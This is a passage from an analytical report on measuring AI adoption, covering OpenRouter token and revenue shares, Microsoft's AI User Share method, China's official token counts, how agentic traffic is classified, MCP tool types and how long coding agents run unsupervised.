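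A new model can also gain traffic by replacing an older one, which isn't diffusion because the customers who upgrade are not new users. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family mainly took traffic from older Sonnets. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without an immediate drop in the use of other models, which looks much more like new demand.

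Releases now come too often for a before-and-after comparison of traffic to tell these cases apart. Across the model versions that Zhang and colleagues tracked, a version's share of revenue fell by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival appeared. It fell by about 21% in the few four-week windows with no such release nearby. A drop after a release is therefore very weak evidence that the release caused it. Zhang and colleagues instead work out which models gained the share that the older version lost, and attribute about four-fifths of the loss over the first year to newer models from rival developers. This result depends on how closely they assume one developer's models substitute for each other. When they assumed closer substitution, the part of the decline due to the developer's own newer models rose from 14% to 36%.

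User retention may be another sign of a new capability. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month in which they first used a model. About 40% of those who began with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, were still active in the fifth month, a far higher share than among later starters. They argue that these users had a task no earlier model could do, and that such groups mark real jumps in capability. The idea is plausible, but it rests on a few models, and early adopters may simply be more committed. The signal is also slow, because open models may well have caught up by the time a five-month retention rate is available, going by the 13-week average above.

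### Thirty weeks of Chinese leadership

In November 2026, Yicai Global reported that Chinese models had processed more tokens on OpenRouter than all others combined for the 30th week in a row. In the week that ended on 22 November, it counted 111.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19.21 trillion for American ones, out of a total of 210 trillion. That leaves 79.63 trillion tokens, or 38% of the traffic, not attributed to any country. The gap exists because the national totals cover only the top nine models, six Chinese and three American, though Yicai doesn't state this directly.

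Chinese models would still lead if every uncounted token had gone to an American model. The American total would then be 98.84 trillion, below the Chinese total, and the six Chinese models alone handled 53% of all traffic. The size of the lead is much less certain. The published totals give a ratio of 5.8 to 1, but the true ratio could be between 1.1 to 1 and 9.9 to 1, depending on who made the uncounted models.

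Week-to-week changes are even less reliable, because the list changes. When a model slips from ninth place to tenth, its entire volume drops out of its country's total. Yicai reported that the Chinese total fell by 6.7% in a week when OpenRouter's overall traffic rose by 8.2%. Yet the three Chinese models whose changes it gives gained about 9 trillion tokens combined. The fall must have come from other models, and some of it may only reflect a change in which models made the list.

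Changes in traffic to one or two models can also greatly affect the comparison between countries. In the week to 7 December, according to OpenRouter, traffic to the leading model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, fell by 28%, and traffic to Tencent's Hy4 flash fell by 65%. Together, the two falls were about 46 trillion tokens, more than twice the American total in Yicai's count. A monthly average of all models would be a better basis for statements about countries.

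"Chinese" here refers to a model's developer, not to its users or where it ran. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), a third-party estimate, ranks the companies that host the models. On 27 November DeepSeek's own servers handled 16.7% of tokens, but its two leading models had taken 38% of the platform's traffic in the week Yicai covered. Other companies, some of them outside China, therefore probably host more than half of DeepSeek's traffic on OpenRouter. The host shares partly reflect OpenRouter's routing software, which long favoured the cheapest host but was recently changed to weigh speed and reliability as well.

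A ranking by spending would very likely reverse the order. Vantage estimated that OpenAI had the highest daily billings on 27 November, but it had only 4.9% of the tokens. Vantage's estimates for 26 August put OpenAI, Anthropic and two Amazon services, one of which sells only Anthropic's Claude, among the five largest hosts by billings. Spending was already concentrated this way in September 2025, when Nagle and Yue's estimates of one week's revenue on the platform were $2.7 million for Anthropic and $76,000 for DeepSeek.

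Vantage's ranking is more credible than its dollar amounts. Vantage puts OpenAI's billings at $6.66 million a day. In OpenRouter's own data for the week of 9 November, agentic keys sent about 79% of the 182 trillion tokens, at $0.12 per million, and accounted for 54% of spending. That implies spending of about $4.6 million a day across the entire platform. Traffic grew by more than a third over the next two weeks, but if spending had grown as fast, the total would still have been below Vantage's figure for OpenAI alone. Applying list prices without the full discount for cached tokens would produce an overestimate like this.

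Neither ranking is correct for every purpose. Yicai Global itself notes that Chinese developers struggle to turn their lead in traffic into revenue, and that OpenRouter's data exclude developers' own services, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps.

### Who is behind the traffic

Those omissions make up nearly all of the market. Nagle and Yue describe OpenRouter as "just under 1%" of the market for inference in 2025, and MIT Sloan, Nagle's business school, specifies that this is a share of spending. Nagle and Yue's own figures would put the share lower, between 0.3% and 0.5%. Those figures imply revenue of about $182 million on the platform in 2025, and their three estimates of the total market range from $35.1 billion to $60.4 billion.

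OpenRouter's users favour cheap models, which could raise its share of the world's tokens, but the evidence only sets an upper limit on that share. OpenRouter processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, or about 36 trillion a day. China's official count had passed 500 trillion a day in June. If both count tokens in a similar way, OpenRouter carries at most about 7% of the world total, and probably much less, because the Chinese figure is months older and leaves out every other country. An estimate of 1 to 2% is consistent with that limit, but nobody can confirm it without a count of the world's tokens.

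The sample is small and does not represent the whole market. Demirer and colleagues describe the typical customer as an app developer, often at a young company. Large firms that negotiate their own contracts are mostly absent. Nagle told MIT Sloan that the platform attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, since it is designed for switching between models. The open-weight share in the wider market is therefore probably lower than 78%, at least for hosted models. However, the sample undercounts small open models because many users run them on their own machines, as Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge.

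In the best check so far on OpenRouter's data, Demirer and colleagues, two of whom work at Microsoft and one partly at Amazon, compared it with daily records of firms that call models through Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Azure's customers are likely to include more established companies, and it handles many more tokens. It processed 100 trillion in the second quarter of 2025, not far below OpenRouter's total for the year to November 2025. On both platforms, most use went to models well below the frontier, which makes the finding less likely to be a quirk of OpenRouter's customers.

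Switching between models seems to differ more between OpenRouter and the firm-level data. Fradkin found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once. In the firm-level data, which run from mid-2023 to mid-2025, at least half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most firms that used several sent over 90% of their traffic to one. A shift that takes weeks on OpenRouter could take much longer in a large company. The Azure data also cover a limited set of models, mainly from OpenAI, so they cannot show customers leaving for Anthropic or Google.

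OpenRouter's growth also reflects both wider use of AI and the platform's own rising popularity. Zhang and colleagues found that the median frontier model version still on sale a year after launch earned only 8% less on the platform than in its first weeks, because total revenue there had grown about twelvefold. If the platform had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the same version's earnings would have fallen by 67 to 78%.

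## Measuring spread across countries and populations

OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so its traffic is a poor measure of how many people in a country use AI. A national adoption rate is the number of users divided by the population. Microsoft publishes such a rate, which it calls AI User Share, for 147 economies. It bases the rate on telemetry, the usage reports that Windows computers send to the company, which record visits to AI websites and apps rather than requests or tokens.

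### From telemetry to an adoption rate

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, define the measure as

AI User Share = (share of Microsoft users who use AI) × (share of the population with a desktop device) × (mobile scaling factor).

Microsoft users count as AI users if they visit any of 19 services, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. Only people with at least 90 minutes of activity in a month are included, because those who rarely use their computer would pull the share down. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out that this threshold applies to all tracked activity, not to time spent on AI tools. One short chat can therefore count as much as daily use.

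Many people don't share telemetry, particularly in parts of Europe. If a country's opt-in rate α is below the global average ᾱ, the researchers mix its observed share of AI users γ with the global average share γ̄:

adjusted share = γ × (α ÷ ᾱ) + γ̄ × (1 − α ÷ ᾱ).

Suppose 40% of the observed users in a country use AI, the global average is 20%, and the country's opt-in rate is half the average. The adjusted share is 30%, halfway between the country's figure and the global average. Mixing the two makes noisy estimates more stable, but it also weakens any warning signal. If AI use among the observed users suddenly rose by 10 points, the adjusted share would rise by only 5.

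The researchers next estimate how many people have a computer. They divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows' market share to get the total number of PCs and tablets, then divide that total by the number of people aged 15 to 64. They rescale the result so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. Despite its name in the formula, this factor is a country's position relative to others, not a measured percentage. If the best-equipped countries bought more computers, the factor would fall in most other countries even though nothing had changed there.

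With a device factor of 0.6, the example country has a desktop share of 18%. The researchers then multiply this by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic. A ratio of 1.5 gives a mobile share of 27%. To avoid counting people twice, they assume that AI use on computers and AI use on phones are statistically independent, and subtract the product of the two shares:

18% + 27% − (18% × 27%) ≈ 40%.

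If everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the correct figure would be 27%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the actual overlap is probably larger than they assume, which would make their estimates somewhat too high.

Only 111 of the 147 economies have enough data for their own estimate. The others receive a regional average, so Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, has the same 8.71% share as Niger and Liberia. A surge in Nigeria alone would look like a smaller rise across the region.

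### The DeepSeek jump

According to Misra and colleagues, 15% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first half of 2025. Across countries, AI use was closely correlated with GDP per person (rank correlation 0.83). Differences in internet access seem to explain much of the gap between rich and poor countries. In the 15 economies with the least access, the average share using AI was 9%, compared with 17% across all 111 economies with their own estimates. Among people who were online, the average was 23% in those 15 economies, slightly above the 20% elsewhere.

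These figures for connected people are unreliable where very few people have internet access. The paper's country table puts Burundi at 55%, close to Singapore's 61%. Burundi has no estimate of its own, so its figure comes from dividing East Africa's average of 6.4% by the small share of Burundi's population that is online. The paper's 15-country comparison excludes such cases.

The clearest sudden change came in China, where the share rose from 8% to 20%, or more than 195 million people, after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a new model for its chatbot in January 2025. The American share stayed at around 25%. Misra and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek brought in new users and kept them, and that their method can detect such shifts "within weeks or even days".

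The size of the jump is uncertain for two reasons. Microsoft's researchers acknowledge that their telemetry covers China only partly. Their list of services also leaves out Doubao, an assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance that was already popular before DeepSeek's launch. Anyone who switched from Doubao to DeepSeek would have been counted as a new AI user, so some of the apparent diffusion may have been people changing products.

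The published series also reflects changes more slowly because it is a three-month average. If the share had risen from 8% to 20% in a single month and stayed there, the average would have been 12% that month, 16% the next, and 20% only in the third.

### Eighteen point eight percent

Microsoft released its figures for the second quarter of 2026 on 21 September, almost twelve weeks after the quarter ended. The table combines the first study and Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) with two press reports on the newest edition, one by IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), and one by the Thai news agency สำนักข่าวอินโฟเควสท์ (2026).

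| AI User Share, % | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1 | 16.3 | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| Global North | 22.9 | 24.7 | 27.5 | 28.8 |
| Global South | 13.1 | 14.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4 | 64.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 58.6 | 60.9 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| South Korea | 25.9 | 30.7 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| United States | 26.3 | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

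The world share corresponds to about a billion people. Microsoft stresses that the gap between North and South is widening, and it grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points over the period. But both shares grew by about a quarter, so the Northern share was about 1.8 times the Southern one at both the start and the end. Whether poorer countries are falling behind depends on whether a policymaker cares about the percentage-point gap or the ratio.

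South Korea shows the largest rise in the table, slightly ahead of the Emirates in percentage points and far ahead in relative terms. Microsoft attributes much of the growth in Asia to models that handle local languages better, and notes that use in South Korea rose by about five points in the half-year when OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than earlier models. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is mostly timing, which is weak when new models appear so often. If the explanation is right, a model's test scores in a language could give advance notice of adoption where people speak it.

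Estimates of the level of AI use are less certain than the trends. A survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that about 55% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2025, roughly twice Microsoft's figure for that half-year. Survey results depend on memory and the wording of the question, but they can include AI use that Microsoft's method misses, such as the use of a feature inside office software.

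The trend would still be usable if the undercount stayed constant, but the undercount could change if people moved their AI use from laptops to phones, because the mobile factor reflects general web traffic, not AI traffic. It could also change as companies build models into their own programs. An employee at the bookkeeping firm whose program checks invoices may depend on a model all day without visiting any of the 19 services.

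### What the providers count

Model providers can directly observe use of their own products, on phones as well as computers. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reported that about 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. The study covered consumer plans, so it left out traffic from companies' programs and most workplace accounts. It counted accounts, so a person with two accounts was counted twice.

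The study also found much faster growth in the poorest countries than in the richest. This can be consistent with the widening gap Microsoft reported, because a country that goes from 2% to 4% doubles its use but gains fewer percentage points than one that goes from 30% to 35%.

Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 used a sample of a million Claude conversations, which software sorted without staff reading them. For each country it calculated

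usage index = (country's share of Claude use) ÷ (country's share of the world's working-age population).

An index value of 1 means that a country's share of Claude use equals its share of population. Israel had the highest value, about 7, followed by Singapore with 4.6. The index is good for comparing countries at one moment but cannot show overall growth, because every value would stay the same if every country doubled its use of Claude.

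Israel ranked only 12th on Microsoft's list for the second half of 2025. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so Anthropic's index partly measures where programmers live. It also leaves out countries where Anthropic doesn't sell access, and people in those countries who buy access through a reseller can appear under another country.

Neither company's data alone can produce a national adoption rate, because many people use several assistants and adding up the providers' users would count them more than once. Microsoft's telemetry avoids some of this double counting because it can count someone once if they visit both ChatGPT and Claude on the same computer.

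### Company token totals

Several companies have also announced how many tokens they process, and each total covers something different.

| Company | Announced total | What it covers | Approximate tokens a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 50 trillion in March 2025 | Models sold through its cloud | 1.6 trillion |
| Google | 1.3 quadrillion a month in October 2025 | Its own products and developers' requests | 43 trillion |
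| ByteDance | 50 trillion a day in December 2025 | Its Doubao models, in its own apps and for customers | 50 trillion |
| China Telecom | More than 120 trillion in October 2026 | Its own token calls | 3.9 trillion |

Google's and Microsoft's totals would not be comparable even if they covered the same month. Google's total includes the AI summaries that appear above search results, so a person who searches for a train timetable can add thousands of tokens without having chosen to use AI. Microsoft's total contains mostly requests that paying customers made on purpose.

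Token totals and user counts also grow at very different rates. OpenRouter's traffic rose from 76.9 trillion tokens in March 2026 to 188.3 trillion in June, according to monthly company data obtained for *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026). That is a 2.5-fold rise in tokens per day, while Microsoft's worldwide AI User Share grew by about 6% between the first and second quarters. The two sources cover different people, but the gap is so large that new users probably explain little of the growth in tokens. An observer with only the token totals could have mistaken heavier use for millions of new users, and most of the change that spring would not have shown up in AI User Share.

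### China's official count

China has a national token count, which stood at about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). The figures for 2025 and March 2026 come from Liu Liehong of the National Data Administration, in an account published by the Fujian provincial government. The doubling times below assume steady growth between consecutive figures.

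| Date | Tokens a day | Doubling time since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About 100 billion | – |
| Start of 2025 | Just over 1 trillion | 3.6 months |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | 1.8 months |
| March 2026 | 140 trillion | 6 months |
| June 2026 | More than 500 trillion | 1.6 months |

Growth slowed sharply in early 2026, but the count then more than tripled in the three months to June. At the previous quarter's pace, it would have reached only about 196 trillion. Growth in OpenRouter's daily tokens instead slowed somewhat, from threefold between December and March to 2.5-fold between March and June.

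The jump could be real growth, a change in what the count includes, or both. A published definition would help settle the question, but there appears to be none. Liu's statements and the press reports do not specify whether the count includes cached input, calls between a company's own services, models on private hardware, or foreign customers of Chinese providers.

The case that the growth is real is based on agents' token use. IT之家's *中国日均词元调用量突破500万亿，国产大模型稳居全球第一梯队* (2026), which takes the June figure from the state broadcaster CCTV, attributes it to agents that repeatedly search, read and call tools, and mentions no change of method. 邢 (2026), a reporter for China City News, quotes An Xiaopeng, a vice-president of Alibaba's cloud business, as saying that agents' token use first exceeded people's in February 2026 and was five times as large by August.

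If people's own use had stayed constant, that shift would have tripled the total in six months, from two parts to six. The official count rose 3.6-fold in three months. Agents could therefore account for most of that increase, but only if most of the shift An described had happened by June and the shift held across the country. People's own use would also have had to grow by about a fifth.

The evidence for a change of scope is circumstantial. CCTV reported the June figure, and the reports name no agency as its source, whereas Liu gave the earlier figures himself. On 7 September, eleven days after CCTV's report, 邢's article on a national data conference where Liu spoke still gave March's 140 trillion as the latest count. The June figure may belong to a different series, or the reporter may have used an old number.

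A small change in the counting rules could produce the whole jump from 140 trillion tokens in March to 500 trillion in June. If the count left out cached input in March but included it in June, and cached input made up 72% of all tokens, the published figure would have risen this much without any growth in use. That share is not extreme, since 92% of the input was cached for the 20-turn agent described earlier.

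Some of the jump is almost certainly real, because agent traffic was growing quickly everywhere else, but it is impossible to tell how much from the published figures. It would be unwise to treat the March and June figures as a trend, let alone base a forecast on them. Figures for both months from one large Chinese provider, counted the same way, would be a much better guide to how fast the market grew.

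### Does OpenRouter carry 2% of the world's tokens?

Borri and colleagues put OpenRouter's share of global token consumption at about 2%, but the Chinese count implies a smaller share for June 2026. At 500 trillion tokens a day, China processed about 15,000 trillion that month. OpenRouter processed 188 trillion, which is 1.3% of the count for China alone.

So either the 2% is too high for June, or the two counts measure different things. A change of scope in the Chinese count can't explain the whole conflict, because it appears in earlier months too:

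| Month | OpenRouter, trillions | World total if OpenRouter had 2% | Comparison, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 22 | 1,120 | Google alone: 1,300 |
| December 2025 | 26 | 1,300 | China: 3,100 |
| March 2026 | 77 | 3,840 | China: 4,340 |
| June 2026 | 188 | 9,420 | China: 15,000 |

The comparison with Google matters most because it doesn't depend on Chinese statistics. If OpenRouter's share were 2%, the world total in each of these months would be smaller than the number of tokens that a single company or country reported.

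The 2% figure could still be right for a narrower market, such as the tokens that developers pay for. OpenRouter's share of those must be higher than its share of all tokens, which include enormous numbers from Google's search summaries and ByteDance's own apps. If China accounts for a third of the narrower market, the Chinese count would have to be almost five times too large for a fair comparison for OpenRouter to have had 2% in June. That is possible if the count includes companies' internal traffic, but nobody outside the agencies and companies involved can check.

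OpenRouter's share may also have risen since June. Its traffic grew from about 6 trillion tokens a day in June to 36 trillion in late November, and China's count would have had to reach roughly 2,900 trillion a day for the share to stay the same. The ceiling of about 7% in the previous section divides November traffic by a June count, so it leaves out any later growth in China's count. For June, the ceiling is 1.3% if the counts are comparable.

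The main results of Borri and colleagues do not depend on the 2%. They compare weekly growth in OpenRouter's agentic tokens with companies' share prices and job advertisements, and a growth rate is the same whatever the platform's market share. They also describe their evidence as "economy-wide", which is less secure because it assumes that OpenRouter's traffic rises and falls with everyone else's. But from December to March, OpenRouter's daily tokens tripled while China's official count rose by 40%.

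## Recognising agents in traffic

To track agentic tokens from week to week, Borri and colleagues needed a rule for identifying them. Request records seldom include the text, so such a rule has to rely on the sender's behaviour. Their rule classifies each response separately, while OpenRouter's own classifier uses all of an API key's activity in a month.

### Signals that separate an agent from a person

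When a person uses a chat window, the time between two requests is mostly spent reading the answer, thinking and typing. When an agent works through a task, the gap lasts only as long as the tool takes to run. A bookkeeping agent, for example, might take half a second to look up a supplier and then send the next request at once. Agents also call tools in most of their requests and keep one conversation going for dozens of turns.

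No single sign reliably identifies an agent. A script that translates product descriptions can send requests as fast as an agent without calling a tool, and a person who asks a chatbot about the weather may trigger a tool call. OpenRouter therefore combines seven signals, including the rate of tool calls, the gap between requests, the number of turns and the number of tools in the input, into a weighted score from 0 to 1 for each API key. It classifies keys that score at least 0.5 as agentic, those under 0.25 as human, and the rest as mixed.

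The two main groups behaved very differently in October 2026:

| | Agentic keys | Human keys |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns per conversation | 112 | 6 |
| Requests that used a tool | 80% | 1% |
| Median gap between requests | 8.5 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Average tokens per request | 86,200 | About 3,500 |

These contrasts are partly circular as evidence that the classifier works. OpenRouter sorts keys by their tool use, turns and timing, so the groups are bound to differ on those measures. A proper test would need keys whose users are known. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, reports errors from a comparable classifier that tries to tell agents from people by how they move through a website. The people it wrongly flagged as agents had typically opened a page, clicked one link and left. On OpenRouter, the equivalent might be a developer who sends a few quick requests to check that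 a tool works.

The labels describe a key's behaviour, not its user, and each label covers all of the key's traffic. Suppose a developer uses one key for both chat and an agent, and the agent sends 10% of the requests. At the October averages, about 9% of the key's requests would use a tool, so the key might well be labelled human. But the agent's requests are so long that they would make up 73% of the key's tokens.

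According to OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026), the company relabels every key each calendar month, so a key that gradually changes its behaviour can switch groups overnight on the first of the next month. OpenRouter's best-known finding is that agents first used more tokens than humans on 6 February 2026, which was in the first full week of a new set of labels. Some of the jump in agents' share may have come from keys that had already changed during January, so the exact date deserves less weight than the trend.

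### Counting responses that end in a tool call

Borri and colleagues classify responses instead of labelling keys. They count all the tokens associated with a response as agentic if OpenRouter recorded that the model ended it by calling an outside tool. The table shows selected months from their series, with the shares for agentic keys where OpenRouter has given them. The October figures for keys come from EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026).

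| Month | Total tokens, trillions | Agentic tokens by tool calls, trillions | Share by tool calls | Share by keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.3% | – |
| April 2025 | 8.3 | 0.6 | 7.2% | – |
| May 2025 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 15.4% | – |
| June 2025 | 9.7 | 0.8 | 8.5% | – |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 8.5% | – |
| October 2025 | 22.4 | 2.3 | 10.3% | 8% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 5.6 | 21.5% | 19% |
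| February 2026 | 47.9 | 21.5 | 44.8% | – |
| March 2026 | 76.9 | 38.9 | 50.6% | – |
| June 2026 | 188.3 | 120.2 | 63.8% | – |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 483.3 | 371.1 | 76.8% | – |
| October 2026 | – | – | – | 76% |
| November 2026 | – | – | – | 79% |

The agentic share doubled in May 2025 and then fell back almost to its earlier level, perhaps because a few large customers started and stopped, so anyone watching for the arrival of agents would have had a false alarm. The weekly series is noisier still. Weekly growth in agentic tokens had a standard deviation of about 36%, while average growth from June 2025 to September 2026, estimated from the monthly figures, was only about 10% a week. A fall of a fifth in one week would not have been unusual.

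The lasting rise began in autumn 2025. Borri and colleagues point out that the share was stable at 8.2–8.7% from June to September, then rose in every month after Anthropic released version 2.0 of its coding agent, Claude Code, on 29 September. The release may have contributed, but the share gained less than two percentage points in each of October and November, then almost ten in December, so later models or products probably mattered at least as much.

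Agentic growth is also less uniform than a single series suggests. Borri and colleagues calculated weekly growth separately for open-weight and closed models and found a correlation of 0.04, so a surge of agents on one kind of model was almost useless for predicting growth on the other in the same week.

### Where the two definitions disagree

The definitions misclassify different requests. The tool-call rule misses the last request of every task, when the agent gives its answer instead of calling a tool. For the 20-turn agent described earlier, that request contains 48,000 of the 580,000 input tokens, so the rule would count 92% of the agent's input. The key-based rule would count all of it if the key were labelled agentic and none of it otherwise. The tool-call rule also counts a person whose chatbot checks the weather, while the key-based rule would exclude that person if the key were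 labelled human.

In the two months with both figures, the shares by keys are only two to three percentage points lower than the shares by tool calls. This agreement is reassuring, but the two rules are not independent, because OpenRouter's classifier uses the rate of tool calls as one of its signals. The underlying data also differ somewhat, since Borri and colleagues count paid use and *Cache is Crucial* leaves out resellers.

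The definitions appear to differ more on when agents took over, but their dates mark different milestones. Agents passed humans in the week of 2 February 2026 when traffic is classified by key. Under the tool-call definition, agentic tokens first exceeded half of a month's total in March. Agentic keys could pass human keys without reaching half of the total, because mixed keys made up the rest.

*AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that agentic use drew level with human use at about 0.51 trillion tokens. The article gives no period, but the number fits a daily total. Borri and colleagues put OpenRouter's average daily traffic at about 1 trillion tokens in January and 1.7 trillion in February, so agentic keys probably accounted for between 30% and 50% of traffic on the day they overtook human use.

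Human use grew alongside agent use, though more slowly. By 10 August, according to 凤凰网, token use had grown 14-fold to 7.3 trillion for agentic keys and 2.8-fold to 1.4 trillion for human keys. In late November, agentic keys used 8.3 times as many tokens as human keys. Agentic keys accounted for 79% of tokens that month, which implies that human keys used roughly a tenth of all tokens and mixed keys slightly more.

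### How much of the traffic is agents?

Even with a single definition, the measured share of agentic traffic depends on the unit. In November 2026, agentic keys accounted for 79% of tokens, 54% of spending and 21% of requests. In December 2025, they accounted for about a fifth of both tokens and spending, so the choice between those two units would have made little difference.

The November shares imply that an average agentic request had about 14 times as many tokens as other requests but cost only about 4 times as much, because most of an agent's tokens are cheap repeated context. Agents' 79% share of tokens is therefore the figure to use for estimating how much text data centres must handle, and their 54% share of spending is the one to use for estimating where revenue comes from.

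Models were still producing more output for human keys than for agentic keys in September, seven months after agents had supposedly overtaken humans. Output and reasoning made up about 12% of the tokens on human keys and 1% of those on agentic keys, while agentic keys used about 7 times as many tokens in the last week of the month. That works out to about 7 output tokens on agentic keys for every 12 on human keys.

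The 21% of requests is also easy to misread, because it doesn't follow that people sent the other 79%. Many developers run programs that send one request at a time and call no tools. Borri and colleagues report on a sample of about 0.1% of requests from June to October 2026, which OpenRouter had sorted by task:

| Task | Share of tokens | Average tokens per request |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks, such as running a workflow | 33.3% | 48,282 |
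| Coding | 33.2% | 61,007 |
| Data extraction and transformation | 6.4% | 9,477, averaged over all other tasks |
| Everything else, led by classification and tagging | 27.1% | As above |

A shop that tags a million product photos overnight has fully automated the job, but its software may never call a tool or hold a conversation. OpenRouter could classify the shop's key as mixed or even human, depending on how it weights the signals. Analysts who look only at the agentic share can miss this kind of automation.

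### What the tools allow agents to do

A tool call may read a calendar or empty a bank account, and neither definition distinguishes between them. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied the tools themselves, specifically those built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is the most common open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers publish small programs called MCP servers, each offering agents one or more tools.

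Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery, found 73,338 possible servers, and used a language model to remove those that were not real servers or had no clearly defined tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. The model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model on 81% of them.

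To estimate use, Stein counted downloads from two large software registries, which covered 3,854 of the servers. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. The share of action tools in downloads grew from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Much of the shift came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Software development accounted for 67% of all tools and 90% of server downloads.

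Stein also estimated the stakes of the tools' use from a U.S. government survey in which workers report how strongly their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Most action tools belonged to occupations in the middle of this scale, such as computer systems administration. Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools usually supported less critical tasks. Medical tools, for example, processed images but did not authorise prescriptions. Stein examined only public tools, and hospitals or banks may well have built riskier ones for their own use.

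Finance was the main exception, with more action tools than expected given its stakes. The number of MCP servers that can make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of public tools grew 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools appear to have grown about as fast as everything else. The rise is therefore not evidence that developers were turning towards payments in particular.

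Public tools may give earlier warning than usage data. Stein found an unofficial Google Calendar tool on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a Calendar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. This is a single example, and Stein doesn't report how often other public tools were followed by a mainstream product.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. An agent that someone sets up on a fresh machine every day may download the same server each time, while a popular server that runs remotely may have no downloads. Stein also had to assume that one installation means one use of every tool on the server. If a server offers ten action tools and one perception tool, and agents use only the perception tool, its downloads still count mostly as action.

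The larger problem is that the method becomes less informative as general-purpose tools spread. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but a browser tool can be used to read the news or submit a loan application. Stein suggests tracking skills, the written instructions that developers publish for particular jobs, because they are more specific. Routers could also publish how often models call each named tool, which would measure actual use rather than installations.

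### How long agents run unsupervised

Companies that make agent software can see more than a router can, including when a user last intervened. Anthropic studied this for Claude Code, and The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces the study's text. The study's main measure is turn length, the time the agent works before it stops or a person steps in.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell slightly. The median stayed at about 45 seconds. A dashboard of average turn lengths might not have shown the increase.

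The increase was fairly smooth across model releases. If better models had caused all of it, the figure should have jumped with each release. Users' growing trust in the agent may explain part of the increase. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises the study, new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval at each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it at least 750 times did so in more than 40%. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

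Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". As support, it cites an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. The overhang may be real, but subtracting one figure from the other doesn't measure it, because METR's figure is the time a human would need, and an agent might finish five hours of human work in 42 minutes.

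Newer evidence suggests agents have become a routine part of some people's work. In a study of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), OpenAI's study of its coding agent Codex, added up the running time of all of each user's agents. It found that OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent turns on an average day, which requires at least three agents working in parallel, even if they run around the clock. The figure had risen by nearly 88% since 7 April. OpenAI's employees use Codex far more intensively than its customers do, so their use shows what is possible and perhaps where other users are heading. The study excludes turns that run as part of a batch script, which a person is least likely to be watching.

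Parallel agents also distort the timing signal that routers rely on. If three agents share a key and each sends a request every 24 seconds, requests arrive under that key every 8 seconds on average. Unless the router separates the conversations, three slow agents that each wait for a person's approval could look like one fast agent working without approval.

### Why volume does not measure autonomy or risk

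An agent's token count depends mainly on how much context it rereads, and supervision barely affects that. When Claude Code asks for permission to edit a file, the user clicks a button on their own computer. The router records only a pause before the next request, which a slow tool could also have caused. Two agents that complete the same 50 steps will produce nearly the same records even if a person approves every step of one and nobody watches the other. Stein similarly argues that tools determine what an agent can do, while its autonomy depends on how the user has configured it.

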